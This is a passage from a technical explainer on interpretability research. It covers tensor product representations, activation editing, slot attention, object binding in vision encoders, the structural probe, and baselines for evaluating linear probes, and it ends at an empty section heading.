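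The best roles were specific to the task and assumed that each token's vector also contains the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would contain "spy" in the role "subject, relative to the object". With these roles, accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks. Roles that put only the current token in each vector did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine information about several tokens.

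### Moving "clever" from subject to object

If a state is a sum of bindings, a researcher can replace one by subtracting it and adding another. To change the list Q M Z to Q M U, they subtract the vector for Z in third position and add the vector for U in third position. This alters every number in the state slightly, because each binding is spread across all the activations.

The same method can change a word's role. In McCoy and colleagues' example, "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", subtracting "clever" as the subject's adjective and adding it as the object's adjective should make the model behave as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edits they scored in GPT-OSS moved modifiers the other way, from object to subject, while the model converted sentences to the present tense. The output was correct for 98.0% of adjectives, 95.8% of relative clauses and 89.2%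 of prepositional phrases. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34, worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

In these experiments, the researchers edited the vector of every token that should have contained the changed binding. When they edited only the vector at the word itself, changing the filler worked almost as well, but changing the role succeeded much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at that word and spreads information about its role over later tokens. Someone who edited only the vector at "clever" could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent whom the word describes.

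A separate experiment tested whether the edits changed grammatical roles or only word order. Edits that matched the word order but not the grammar mostly failed, although some involving relative clauses succeeded up to about half the time.

### Combinations the equation has not seen

None of this rules out a separate vector for each role-filler combination. If W and the other vectors are flexible enough, a tensor product equation can act as a lookup table that stores "cats as subject" and "cats as object" independently.

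McCoy and colleagues tested for this by withholding some combinations of letter and position while fitting the equation. For example, they used lists with C in other positions and lists with other letters in third position, but no list with C in third position. They then tested the equation on lists containing the withheld combinations. If C's vectors in different positions were unrelated, the equation could not predict the vector for C in third position.

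The researchers compared the results with a generous baseline. If n combinations in a list are new, a guesser who knows the n leftover letters and the n empty places will match them all correctly once in n! attempts, or one time in six when n is 3. The equation beat this baseline in every small network except a transformer trained to interleave lists, in the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, and in all six GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic. The researchers also checked their test on artificial models whose structure they knew, and it succeeded only where fillers and roles combined systematically.

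The withheld combinations had appeared in the networks' own training data, so the test examines how the networks' states are organised, not how well they handle new combinations. Other studies have found that networks often fail with new combinations, for instance when a word that appeared only as a subject in training is used as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training.

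### Four methods from one equation

Zhang and McCoy use the same equation to explain why several common inspection methods work. They began with recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' states with the equation's output, 99.97% of the answers were correct, even though the average R² was only 0.94. The unexplained 6% of the variance apparently mattered little to the output. For simple sentences, R² was above 0.90 in embedding models but only above 0.60 in language models, so a language model's vector at the full stop could also hold a good deal of other information.

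**Analogies.** Researchers have long known that some vectors obey relations such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. For sequences, the equation predicts that

h(2, 1, 7) − h(3, 1, 0) + h(3, 5, 0) = h(2, 5, 7)

Everything in the second and third states cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in second place, which is W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂). When Zhang and McCoy calculated this change from the fitted equation, the analogies worked at least as well as they did with states taken from the network.

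**Linear probes.** One can find the filler in a given role by subtracting b, applying an approximate inverse of W, unbinding the role and comparing the result with each filler vector. For the cube, unbinding gave (1, 2), whose dot product with red is 5 and with blue is 0. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single linear probe. Probes built this way largely matched trained ones and did badly in the same places.

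**Sparse autoencoders.** If each dictionary vector represents one filler in one role, the autoencoder's weights can also be calculated from the equation. Dictionaries built this way reconstructed the states with an average R² of 0.96, usually slightly lower than that of trained dictionaries. Their features often matched the intended concepts better than an ordinary autoencoder's did, but Zhang and McCoy had specified those concepts in advance.

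Activation patching copies a state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. For two prompts that differ only in their subject, the equation predicts that the states differ by W((f₁ − f₂) ⊗ r), where r is the role of subject. Using this predicted difference instead of the copied state gave almost identical results in three language models, with correlations of at least 0.9998 across layers and positions.

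The derivations show that the four methods are compatible with tensor products, but they aren't strong evidence for tensor products. All four would also work if each word-role pair had its own unrelated vector, provided those vectors were summed. In a tensor product, each pair's vector is built from a filler vector and a role vector that other pairs reuse, and the tests on unseen combinations test this much more directly. Zhang and McCoy ran a small test of this kind, and their equation also generalised to the withheld pairs.

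### Squares and colours on a game board

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for shared parts in OthelloGPT, where separate directions were already known to work. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet linear probes can read the whole board from its internal states. The probes use three directions for each of the 64 squares (current player's piece, opponent's piece and empty), or 192 in total.

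Their probe instead learns one vector for each square, one for each of the three contents (which they call colours), and a linear map from the model's state to a matrix B. The score for colour c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f_c

which unbinds the square and compares the result with the colour. The probe reached 99% accuracy, the same as the separate linear probes, with 58% as many parameters. A generic compression of the 192 directions to the same size reached only 85%. When Lee and colleagues used the probe to change squares in the model's internal board, its predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules required, though edits with ordinary linear probes also worked well.

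Accuracy alone is weak evidence that OthelloGPT shares parts in this way. As a control, the researchers gave every square-colour pair its own random vector, represented each board as the sum of its pairs' vectors, and trained the same kind of probe on these sums. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, even though the vectors shared no parts.

The learned square vectors are better evidence. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in the probe's vector space were also its neighbours on the board, far more than in the controls. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random code. Lee and colleagues still decline to claim that the model itself stores the board as a tensor product.

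### What a good fit leaves open

In all these studies, the analyst supplied the roles. A role scheme that fits the network may contain more distinctions than the network makes. If a network tracks only positions from the left, an equation whose roles combine positions from the left and the right can still fit it perfectly by ignoring the position from the right. To find out which distinctions the network makes, a researcher would have to remove roles until the fit got worse, which McCoy and colleagues leave for later work. An earlier version of DISCOVER learned its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it because they wanted to test the form of the representation separately from its contents.

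The inputs were also simple. Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. McCoy and colleagues generated their more varied sentences from a small grammar. In ordinary text, it is often unclear what the roles should be, and tone or topic may not fit into a list of fillers. None of these experiments used photographs, so they don't show whether vision transformers bind the properties of objects in the same way.

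Ordinary probe results can be hard to interpret when roles and fillers are multiplied together. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. Linear probes on the full state at the end of the sentence identified who did what to whom with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy. In a small subspace of directions associated with individual words, accuracy was only 57% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. A random subspace of the same size did slightly better in all three models, at 59% to 64%. The full state evidently contains the information about roles, but mostly outside the word-associated directions.

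When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on some pairs of nouns and tested it on a new pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%. This looks like evidence against a shared code for roles, but the tensor product equation also predicts that such a probe will not transfer reliably. Swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the state by

W((doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient))

where the agent acts and the patient is acted upon. The direction of this change depends on the nouns, so a probe that has learned it for one pair has no reason to work for another. That would explain a score near 50%, but not one so far below it, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to their experimental set-up.

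A good fit also doesn't show that the network itself binds with the tensor product. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) describes alternatives that keep the result the same length as the original vectors, such as multiplying them number by number. With the vectors used earlier, red × cube is (1, 2) and blue × ball is (2, 1), which add up to (3, 3). The other picture gives (3, −3), so the two pictures still get different vectors. But these numbers are the diagonal entries of the tensor product matrices, and a suitable W can select them. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major codes of this kind are special cases of their equation, so DISCOVER would fit any of them.

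They accept this limit because they claim only that networks multiply fillers by roles, using some kind of product, and add the results. They also don't claim that a transformer builds its states by computing tensor products. Dhayalkar suggests that attention might do the unbinding, with the query specifying a role, the keys marking which positions have it and the values supplying the fillers. This is an interpretation of attention, not an experimental result, and Dhayalkar expects it to hold only approximately, since keys overlap and attention often spreads over many positions.

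## Sets and graphs: objects, trees and relations

A tensor product needs a role for every filler, and some inputs have no obvious roles. A sentence has a subject and an object, but nothing makes the cube in a picture "object 1" and the ball "object 2". A set contains the objects in no order, and a graph adds the relations between them. Engineers have built networks around both formats, and researchers also look for them in ordinary encoders and language models, which store only vectors.

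### What makes a representation a set

A representation of a set must not depend on the order of its members. If a function f takes the members as input, then f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₂, x₁), and the same holds for longer lists. Mathematicians call this permutation invariance. For example, a sum is permutation invariant because adding (2, 1) and (0, 3) gives (2, 4) in either order. A function that returns one vector per member can instead be permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way.

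What a set can record depends on its members. A set of separate properties can't show which colour goes with which shape. A set of whole objects can, and even a sum over the objects can preserve this information. Suppose red and cube each count as 1, blue and ball each count as −1, and every object has the vector (colour, shape, colour × shape):

| | Red cube, blue ball | Blue cube, red ball |
|---|---|---|
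| Cube | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Ball | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Sum | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) |

The first two numbers add up the properties separately and can't distinguish the pictures. The third, a very small role-filler product, can.

A sum also depends on how many times an object is repeated. The vectors for two identical red cubes add up to twice the vector for one cube, but their average is the same as the vector for one. A set that can contain repeats is called a multiset, or bag.

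The patch vectors in a vision transformer are only partly a set. Shuffling the vectors leaves the final class token unchanged, but each vector encodes its patch's position, so rearranging the patches in the picture would produce different vectors. Each vector is in effect a pair of content and position. The vectors also don't correspond to individual objects, since a large cube may cover thirty patches and a small ball two.

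### Captions as bags of words

A bag-of-words model treats a caption as a multiset of words, ignoring their order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models that match pictures with captions do better than this. Each test paired a picture with its correct caption and a version with two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would succeed half the time.

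CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time when the swap involved attributes, 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs. BLIP, a model that also writes captions, scored 88% on attributes but only 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs.

The training task may explain this. CLIP learns to pick the matching caption from a batch, and few of the other captions contain the same words in a different order. A model can therefore do well in training without recording who is eating whom. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in captions or rearranged pieces of the pictures, most models became only slightly worse at matching captions to pictures. Adding captions with swapped words to the training batches as wrong answers improved the scores significantly.

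These results left open whether the embeddings lack the information or the comparison between them fails to use it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) separated the two possibilities with synthetic scenes of two objects. CLIP again did little better than chance at choosing between correct and swapped captions, scoring 50% to 56% on three datasets. But linear probes identified a given object's attribute, such as its colour, with 95% to 99% accuracy from the picture's embedding alone, and with at least 99% accuracy from the caption's. The probes were tested on pairs of object and attribute that were absent from their training data.

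As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to recognise which attributes were present. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for pictures and 85% for text. The evidence is stronger for pictures, because a text encoder can apparently keep much of the binding information without being trained to use it.

The researchers also trained a linear map on CLIP's text embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers. With both encoders frozen, the map made CLIP much better at choosing the right caption. The 2022 description still holds for how CLIP compares pictures with captions, but it is wrong about what each embedding contains, at least for simple scenes. In the crowded SigLIP scenes described earlier, averaging the patch vectors lost nearly all such information.

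### How slot attention divides up a picture

A network can also have a separate vector for each object by design. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a module that turns a large set of vectors for locations into a small set of vectors called slots. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a feature map and adds a position code at each location.
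2. The module draws its starting slots at random from a single bell curve, whose mean and spread it has learned.
3. Each slot produces a query, and each location produces a key and a value. The dot product of a query and a key is the slot's score for that location.
4. A softmax over the slots divides each location among them.
5. Each slot rescales its shares so that they sum to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.
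6. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous vector. Steps 3 to 6 run three times.

The competition happens in step 4. Ordinary attention applies the softmax over locations, so two slots could both concentrate on the cube. In slot attention, every location has a total of 1 to give away, and whatever one slot gains, the others lose. Here is one round with two slots and three locations:

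| Location | Scores of A and B | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Ball | 0 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Background | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Slot A's shares add up to 1.5, so its new content is 59% cube, 8% ball and 33% background. That makes its next query more like the cube's key, and further rounds can sharpen the division. If slot B had also scored 2 for the cube, each slot would have received half of it.

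Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot into its own picture and a mask, which sets how much that picture contributes at each pixel. The network learns to make the combined pictures match the original image. Locatello and colleagues compared the masks with the true objects, leaving out the background. They used the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings; 100 is perfect and chance gives about 0. Slot attention scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5 on three synthetic datasets, while an ordinary network in its place scored 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1.

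The slots form a set, because reordering the locations doesn't change them and reordering the starting slots only reorders the results. All slots share the same weights, so any slot can hold any object, and a trained model can run with more slots than it had in training. This also means that slot 3 may contain the cube in one picture and the background in the next. Anyone comparing slots across pictures has to match them first, because an average of slot 3 over many pictures would be meaningless.

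The symmetry also means that two slots with the same vector get the same scores, and so the same update, in every later round. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out that slots can become similar even when their starting values are random. One object may then end up in several slots, a problem that *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) also describes. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) accordingly treats slots as object-like components, with no guarantee that each one is a single physical object.

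### Slots against general encoders

Reconstructing pixels worked less well on realistic pictures, so later slot models such as DINOSAUR reconstruct the patch vectors of a large pretrained encoder. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained for segmentation separate objects much better than slot models do. In synthetic scenes of 11 to 23 objects, a segmentation model called HQES scored 87.2 on the adjusted Rand index, against 71.1 for the best slot models. On a stricter measure of how well the masks fit the objects, it scored 63.8 against 29.9.

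Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the goal of separating objects is largely met. Software such as HQES can cut each object out of the picture and encode it on its own, which gives a set with one vector per object. They want the field to test what such sets are useful for. This is sensible advice for anyone who needs the set, but HQES learned from pictures in which people had outlined the objects, so its success doesn't show what a network can discover about objects without those outlines.

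One proposed benefit is that a set of objects should make unfamiliar combinations easier to handle. Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with questions about synthetic scenes. In one of their three visual worlds, shape, size and material gave 192 possible objects. The researchers kept 20% of these for testing and trained on 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard). A small transformer answered the questions from either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or seven slots built from them:

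| Input | Layers in the question-answering model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch vectors | 2 | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Slots | 2 | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| Patch vectors | 5 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Slots | 5 | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

Slots helped the smaller model a lot, but most of their advantage disappeared with the larger one. The patch vectors evidently contain the information, and a larger model can learn to extract it. Differences were smaller in the other two worlds. Seven averages from a standard clustering method did much worse than seven slots, so having fewer vectors isn't enough to explain the benefit. But the slot module had extra training on pictures from each world, while DINOv2 didn't, and that may explain part of the slots' lead.

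The question-answering model also limited performance. Even when Kapl and colleagues gave it the true properties of every object, it had trouble reaching 80% after the hard training. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) proposes a broader test that uses slots as the visual input to a vision-language model. Scores on that test depend both on what the slots contain and on how easily the language model can learn to use them.

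### Objects inside ordinary vision encoders

An ordinary encoder has no slots, so any information about objects must be in its patch vectors or its attention. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (Khajuria, Dias and colleagues, 2024) tested nine encoders on photographs with a main object, such as a dog, and a secondary one, such as a chair. In BLIP, a linear probe on the CLS token identified the main object with 91% accuracy and the secondary one with 66%. When the probe used the average of the object's own patches instead, accuracy was 92% for the main object and 81% for the secondary one.

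The patches also carried information about objects they didn't cover, though. In a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs, a patch from anywhere in the picture identified the main object 84% of the time, compared with 88% for a patch on the object. Grouping the patches by object would therefore not give a set in which each member describes only one object.

Later studies ask whether the encoder records which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to take two patch vectors and decide whether they came from the same object. A probe that simply adds a score for each patch can't do this. If a cube patch scores a and a ball patch scores b, two cube patches score 2a, two ball patches 2b and a mixed pair a + b, which is always halfway between. No cut-off puts both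 matching pairs on one side and the mixed pair on the other. The most successful probe instead converts patches x and y to shorter vectors and takes their dot product:

score = (W₁x)ᵀ(W₂y) + b

The probe makes the same kind of comparison that attention makes between a query and a key. Its best accuracy was 90.2% on DINOv2, 84.2% on a model trained with category labels, 82.9% on CLIP and 76.3% on MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden patches. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. In a picture with identical red cars, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the cars from one another, but its later layers increasingly grouped them.

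A high average can hide where such a probe fails. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probability of a "same object" answer falls as the distance d between two patches of an object grows, roughly following

P(same) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

In photographs from the COCO collection, DINOv3's probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart, with a range λ of about 5.5 patches. In another collection, accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance.

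Singal found the decline with three kinds of probe and attributes it to the encoder. But all three learned from pairs of patches, and two patches from the same object tended to be closer together than two from different objects, so the probes may have learned to use closeness as a clue.

In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) removed closeness as a clue. For example, they compared two patches of one zebra with one patch from each of two zebras, the same distance apart and in the same direction. They trained no probe and took similarities directly from the encoder's vectors and attention heads. The score was the chance that a same-zebra pair would rank above a mixed pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Before the matching, closeness alone had scored 0.79.

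Across eight encoders, similarity between patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63. Comparisons based on attention, in heads chosen on separate pictures, reached 0.62 to 0.81. The encoders seem to separate individuals mainly by where each patch gets its information. Sabri and colleagues summarise this as a patch's "address", the average position that it attends to:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the position of patch j and Aᵢⱼ is the attention from patch i to patch j. The head and torso of one person look different but have nearly the same address. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a picture, each had its own address. Moving one zebra moved its address but barely affected the other's.

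An edit confirmed that the spatial part of the query controls where the head attends. In photographs of several people, the researchers took a patch on one person and replaced the spatial part of its query with that of a patch on someone else. The head's attention moved to the second person, while a random change of the same size had little effect. Later heads still favoured the first person, so the edit redirected one head's attention without changing which person the network as a whole assigns the patch to.

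MAE's results depend heavily on which internal state is tested. It scored barely above the baseline in Li and colleagues' test and close to chance in Singal's, both of which used patch vectors, but it scored highest of the eight encoders in Sabri and colleagues' main test of attention.

### From sets to graphs

"Belongs to the same object as" is a relation between two patches, and a graph is the usual format for relations. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and an edge can have a direction and a label. If the patches are nodes and an edge joins every two patches of the same object, each object becomes a separate cluster. A tree is a graph in which exactly one path connects any two nodes. The nodes of a graph, like the members of a set, have no order, so renumbering them doesn't change the graph if the edges still join the same nodes.

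As a set of objects, the familiar scene is {red cube, blue ball}. As a graph, it has a node for the cube with the label "red", a node for the ball with the label "blue", and an edge labelled "left of" from the cube to the ball. The formats respond differently to changes in the picture:

| Change | Bag of properties | Set of objects | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objects swap colours | Same | Different | Different |
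| The objects swap places | Same | Same | Different |
| The ball moves further right | Same | Same | Same |

If each object also had coordinates, as in an explicit scene description, the set would reflect all three changes. The graph encodes "left of" directly, but it omits the exact distance and any relation that nobody chose to include, such as which object is larger.

Some networks receive a graph as part of their input. In a graph neural network, each node v updates its vector h using those of its neighbours:

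h′ᵥ = φ(hᵥ, Σ ψ(hᵤ))

The sum runs over the neighbours u, and φ and ψ are learned functions. The order of the neighbours doesn't affect the sum. The edges come from the data, so finding them in such a network doesn't show that it learned them. A transformer layer works similarly, but joins every position to every other and calculates the strength of each edge as an attention weight. These edges show where information moved, which may not match any relation in the picture or sentence.

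Other models produce a graph as output. A scene graph lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them, and models often learn to produce one from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 pictures annotated this way. A correct scene graph is weak evidence about a model's internal states. In 2018, Rowan Zellers and colleagues beat earlier models with a method that chose each relation using only the labels of the two objects, by taking the most common relation for that pair in the training data. For a man and a horse, for example, such a method could output "riding" regardless of where the man was in the picture.

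A researcher can also look for a graph in states that are only vectors. Dhayalkar describes how one vector could hold a tree or graph by binding each edge or branch to a role and adding up the results. Alternatively, each node could have its own vector, and the distances between vectors could indicate the edges.

### The structural probe

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tested this second possibility in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Their graph was a sentence's dependency tree, in which each word is a node and edges connect words to the words they depend on. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on the verb, so each noun is one edge from the verb and two edges from the other noun.

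The structural probe learns a matrix B that makes squared distances between word vectors match these path lengths:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of edges between words i and j

Suppose a model gives "cats" the vector (1, 0, 5), "chase" (0, 0, 2) and "dogs" (0, 1, −3), and that B simply drops the third number:

| Pair | Path length | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
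| cats, chase | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| chase, dogs | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| cats, dogs | 2 | 66 | 2 |

The third number may carry other information, such as what the words mean. The tree is visible only in the part of the space that B keeps.

Squaring the distance is essential. If a verb has three dependents, each is one step from the verb and two steps from the other dependents. With ordinary distances, the verb would have to be the midpoint between every pair of dependents, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, each edge can be perpendicular to all the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of the edges along a path add up to the squared distance between its ends. Any tree of n words fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions this way.

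To test the probe on a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning calculated the distance between every pair of words and connected the words by the tree with the smallest total distance. For the best layers of BERT-large, about 82% of the edges were correct, compared with about 49% for joining each word to the next and about 60% for the same probe on a network with random weights above its word vectors. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its vector, and found the top word in about 90% of sentences.

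These results persuaded many researchers that BERT encodes syntax trees, but word meanings can also help a probe guess the edges. For example, "cats" is a likely subject for "chase" whatever the grammar. In 2021, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested probes on grammatical sentences in which invented words replaced the meaningful ones. Scores fell for every model, by an average of 15.4 percentage points for one of the two probes. Most models still beat the baselines, but by much less. Some of the drop may have occurred because BERT wasn't trained on the invented words.

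Maudslay and other colleagues had already compared the structural probe with a simple parser of the same size, trained on the same vectors. The parser found more of the correct edges in most languages, by 11 points in English, but the probe did better on a measure of overall distances. Squared distance is therefore one way to read the tree, but it may not be the best fit for the vectors. The original probe returns edges without directions or labels. In 2024, Pablo Diego-Simón and colleagues extended it to read the type of each dependency from the direction between the two words' vectors.

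### Graphs learned from the prompt

A dependency tree reflects grammar that the model could have learned in training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2024), Core Francisco Park and colleagues tested whether a model can arrange words by a graph that exists only in its prompt. They assigned unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", to the points of a grid, then moved at random between neighbouring points and recorded the word at each. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the resulting list.

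With a long enough list, the model mostly continued with words that were valid next steps. When the researchers averaged the model's states for each word and plotted them along the main directions of variation, the words formed the grid. The change was fairly sudden as the prompt grew. When they instead arranged weekdays around a ring in scrambled order, the usual weekly circle still dominated, and the new ring appeared only in less prominent directions.

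A grid in the plot doesn't mean that the model has worked out a map. Suppose that four words A, B, C and D form a ring, that their original vectors are perpendicular with length 1, and that the model merely adds the previous word's vector to each word's state. The word before A is B half the time and D the other half, so A's average state is

A + ½B + ½D

The original vectors are all a squared distance of 2 apart. In the averaged states, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and still 2 between opposite words. Four points with these distances form a flat square, and the words sit around it in ring order. The ring appears even though the model only kept a trace of the previous word.

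Predicting the next step only requires knowing each word's neighbours, so it doesn't rule this mechanism out. A harder test would be to have the model find the shortest route between two distant words. If it succeeded, researchers could move one word's state to another place in the grid and check whether the route changed to match.

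## Testing what can be read out with probes

Many of the results so far depend on probes, which are often the first method to try because they take little compute and need only labelled examples. But a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

### Training a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the basic idea simple, but reviews a long list of limitations. The usual procedure has six steps:

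1. Choose a property, such as a word's part of speech, and a state, such as the vector at that word after layer 6. As the SigLIP experiment showed, the layer and the way of pooling can decide the result.
2. Collect labelled examples in which nothing else predicts the label.
3. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, and keep near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, in the same set.
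4. Choose the probe's capacity. Linear probes have the least, and hidden layers add more.
5. Fit the probe with the network's weights frozen. Most researchers also penalise large weights, and use the validation set to decide how strongly.
6. Score the probe on the test set and compare it with baselines.

In step 4, the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that an ordinary classifier should be as accurate as possible, whereas a probe should measure how easily a property can be decoded. A large probe may learn the task itself, and needs more labelled data.

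Each baseline in step 6 exposes a different fault:

| Baseline or test | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common label | The score is high only because one label is common |
| Random labels | The probe can memorise answers |
| Untrained copy of the network | The information was easy to read without any training |
| Raw input, such as pixels | The network added nothing to what the input already made readable |
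| New combinations of familiar properties | The probe relies on another property that usually occurs with the target |

### Random labels

If a state preserves everything in the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. For a part-of-speech probe, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used in the real task, so "chase" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. The assignments follow no rule, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

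They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early model that computes a vector for each word in context:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer barely lowered its score on the real task and made it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, didn't reliably help.

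Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

A control task is meant to measure the probe, but a state that clearly identifies each word makes the task easier for any probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although the method had ranked as the most selective in other tests in the paper.

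Probes on an untrained network can also be selective, so the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang themselves recommend using control tasks alongside baselines with random representations.

The control has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used probes to predict numbers as well as categories. For the controls, the researchers shuffled the targets, trained the probe again, and averaged over ten repetitions. For numerical targets they report

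1 − (error on the real targets / error on the shuffled targets)

so an average error of 300 km, against 1,200 km with shuffled targets, would score 0.75.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a likely shortcut for the probes was to detect only how early a state came. One control gave every state at the same position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, so they could distinguish successes from failures among states at the same position.

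### An untrained copy

The random-network baseline keeps the labels but replaces the network with an untrained copy. Two different words still produce different vectors after passing through the random layers, and a probe can often use the difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on B untrained copies, and calculates

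p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 copies match the real network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is too high to reject chance at the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The researchers ran the test on BERT, using 100 untrained copies for comparison. Probes on every layer of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the untrained copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the untrained copies. The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, but so can the untrained copies, because much of it comes from the identity of the words and random layers preserve it.

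A third experiment used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. A probe on only the last layer would have shown that the model contains information about where places are, but not that most of it was already in the embeddings.

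### New combinations

An ordinary test set contains the same combinations of properties as the training set. If red objects are usually cubes in both, a probe meant to detect red can score well by detecting cubes instead. Testing it on red balls would reveal the mistake.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, trained linear probes on 10% of the possible combinations of properties in each of three image datasets, then tested them on unseen combinations. One dataset, dSprites, has simple shapes that vary in six properties, including size, colour and position. The researchers also measured how closely a sum of one vector per property matched each embedding. This sum explained 40% to 60% of the variance in trained models, after adjustments to remove irrelevant and dominant directions, and 12% to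 42% in an untrained one. Probes did better on new combinations in models whose embeddings fitted the sum better.

They also prove that this is necessary under certain conditions when each property has two values. If linear probes succeed on every combination, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on, then the embeddings must be exact sums, and the change for one property must be perpendicular to the change for any other. Real models fall well short of this structure, and the requirement of identical probabilities is very strict, so the correlation is better evidence about actual models than the proof is.

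### Why random features are often enough

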